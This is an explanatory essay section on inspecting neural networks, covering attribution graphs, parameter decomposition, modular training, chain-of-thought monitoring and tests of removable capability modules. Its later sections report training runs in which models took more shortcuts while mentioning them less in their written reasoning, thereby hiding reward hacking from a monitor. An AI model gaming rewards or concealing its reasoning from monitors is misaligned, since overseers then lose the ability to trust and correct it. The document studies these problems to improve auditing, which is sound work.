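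Attribution graphs trace how a network's features produce an answer. To build one, researchers replace the MLP layers with a more readable substitute made of features, run one prompt through it, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that it had used the state as an intermediate step.

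This explanation is impressive, but each graph describes only one prompt, and the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To show that a network cannot design a virus, an inspector would need a graph for every way of asking it to.

Parameter decomposition works on the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each table of weights $W$ into a sum of very simple tables, each the product of one column $u_c$ and one row $v_c^{\top}$:

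$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c\,v_c^{\top}$$

A small helper network estimates how much each piece matters for each input. The method then randomly weakens the pieces that seem unimportant and adjusts the split until weakening them no longer changes the output. If the method succeeds, any one input needs only a few pieces.

Decomposing a network into pieces that add up to the whole comes closest to giving a complete list of what it can do, because no part of the network is left out. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this method on small networks whose correct decomposition they already knew. In a large language model, an inspector would still have to work out what each piece does, and a capability such as exploit writing might depend on thousands of pieces that are also used for ordinary programming.

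None of these methods has yet produced a checklist that an inspector could use for a large model, and measurements from 2026 suggest why this is difficult. In the mixture-of-experts models that Zhou and colleagues studied, the most important units differed even between two samples of the same kind of text. An inspector listing a model's medical units could therefore get a different list from each set of medical texts.

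### Training a network to have separable parts

Perhaps developers could make a network easier to inspect by training it to have a tidier structure. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes early attempts to do this. It reports that trained networks often divide more readily than randomly initialised ones into groups of units, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. It also describes ways to strengthen this effect during training with little loss of accuracy. The hope was that engineers could then study one group at a time.

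In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested what such groups contain. They added a term to the training loss that discourages connections between clusters of units, and tried it on image classifiers and on language models including GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. The clusters became more separate and the circuits the models used for a task became smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialised by task.

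A penalty on connections doesn't push training to put virology in one cluster and cooking in another, because clusters that each do a bit of everything can also satisfy it. Gradient routing uses labels to specify what belongs where. Separate wiring may still help someone understand a small circuit, but an inspector can't tell from it which cluster to worry about.

### Checking what passes between parts

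In a modular system, an inspector can examine the messages between parts, even if the parts themselves are unreadable. Suppose a self-driving system passes its planner a list of road users, and one entry reads "pedestrian, 40 m ahead, 3 m to the right, walking left at 1.4 m/s". The inspector can replay thousands of recorded scenes for which the true positions have been measured, and count how often the list leaves out a pedestrian or gets the speed wrong. They can count these errors separately for night, rain or people pushing bicycles. They can also test the planner alone, without endangering anyone, by adding an imaginary pedestrian to the list and checking whether the planned path changes.

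All this assumes that the planner acts on the list. To check, the inspector can delete a real pedestrian from the list while leaving her in the camera images. If the car still brakes, the planner is getting information about her from another source. That may well make the car safer, but the list's error rate is then a poor guide to the car's error rate. Waymo's components exchange embeddings as well as readable objects, so an inspector would need this kind of test to find out how much the readable part matters. If the list is only a side output, as in the two-output network that Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe, editing it does not change how the car drives.

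A language model's written reasoning has a similar problem, because the model can reason without writing everything down. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads it can catch cheating that is hard to spot from the actions alone. The model also uses what it has written to choose its next words, so the text is partly a real interface.

Anthropic ran a version of the deletion test on Mythos Preview. It replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, so the original wording was not carrying a hidden code. However, the model did slightly better on some problems when its reasoning was replaced with meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" than when it had no extra text, so it can do some useful calculation unrelated to the words on the page. Anthropic expects this calculation to be much weaker than ordinary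 reasoning because it cannot proceed through many steps in sequence. The company therefore claims only that if a topic does not appear in the reasoning, the model is probably not doing long, step-by-step thinking about it. It has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of how it reasons.

### When training changes the reasoning

Developers can also damage this interface by accident. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away.

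The model was taking more shortcuts, as signs of them in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs are a fair count, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to mention them less.

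Anthropic has made a similar mistake. A technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, and also affected two earlier models. Anthropic does not know how much this changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it may have affected their ability to keep secrets. This somewhat weakens the case for the August claim, which rests partly on evidence that models have difficulty leaving things out of their reasoning.

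The same thing could happen to a list of road users. If engineers rewarded a driving network for reporting fewer doubtful objects, it might learn to leave them off the list while still steering around them. An inspector therefore needs to know how the developer trained an interface as well as what passes through it.

### Testing with a module on and off

If a module can be removed, an inspector can use it to check whether a capability test works. With GRAM, for example, the inspector can run the same virology test on the same model with the virology module on and with it off. If the model fails with the module off, the questions may have been too hard or the prompts badly written. But if it passes with the module on, the test works, and the module must have made the difference. When an ordinary model fails a virology test, the inspector can't check the test this way.

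Inspectors can also check part of the claim without running the model. If the developer has deleted the module from the public copy, the file will be smaller, and inspectors can compare it with the vetted laboratory's copy to confirm that everything else is identical. If the developer has instead left the module in the file and set its switch to zero, anyone who has the file can set the switch back.

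Neither check rules out virology knowledge in the remaining parameters. Some is to be expected, because GRAM's shared parameters also learn from some of the virology text. The amount can also vary with the design. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of story topics with their own modules from 4 to 20, the model became modestly better at the topics whose modules were off, although a clear gap remained. The inspector should therefore fine-tune the model with the module off and compare it with a model that was never trained on the virology data. Modules were supposed to make training that second model unnecessary, so in practice a developer might make the comparison only on smaller versions.

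An audit that skips fine-tuning could seriously overestimate how well a capability has been removed. REX's removable experts looked very effective when the model was tested with them on and off, but further training on ordinary instructions restored much of the hazardous biology knowledge in the version without them.
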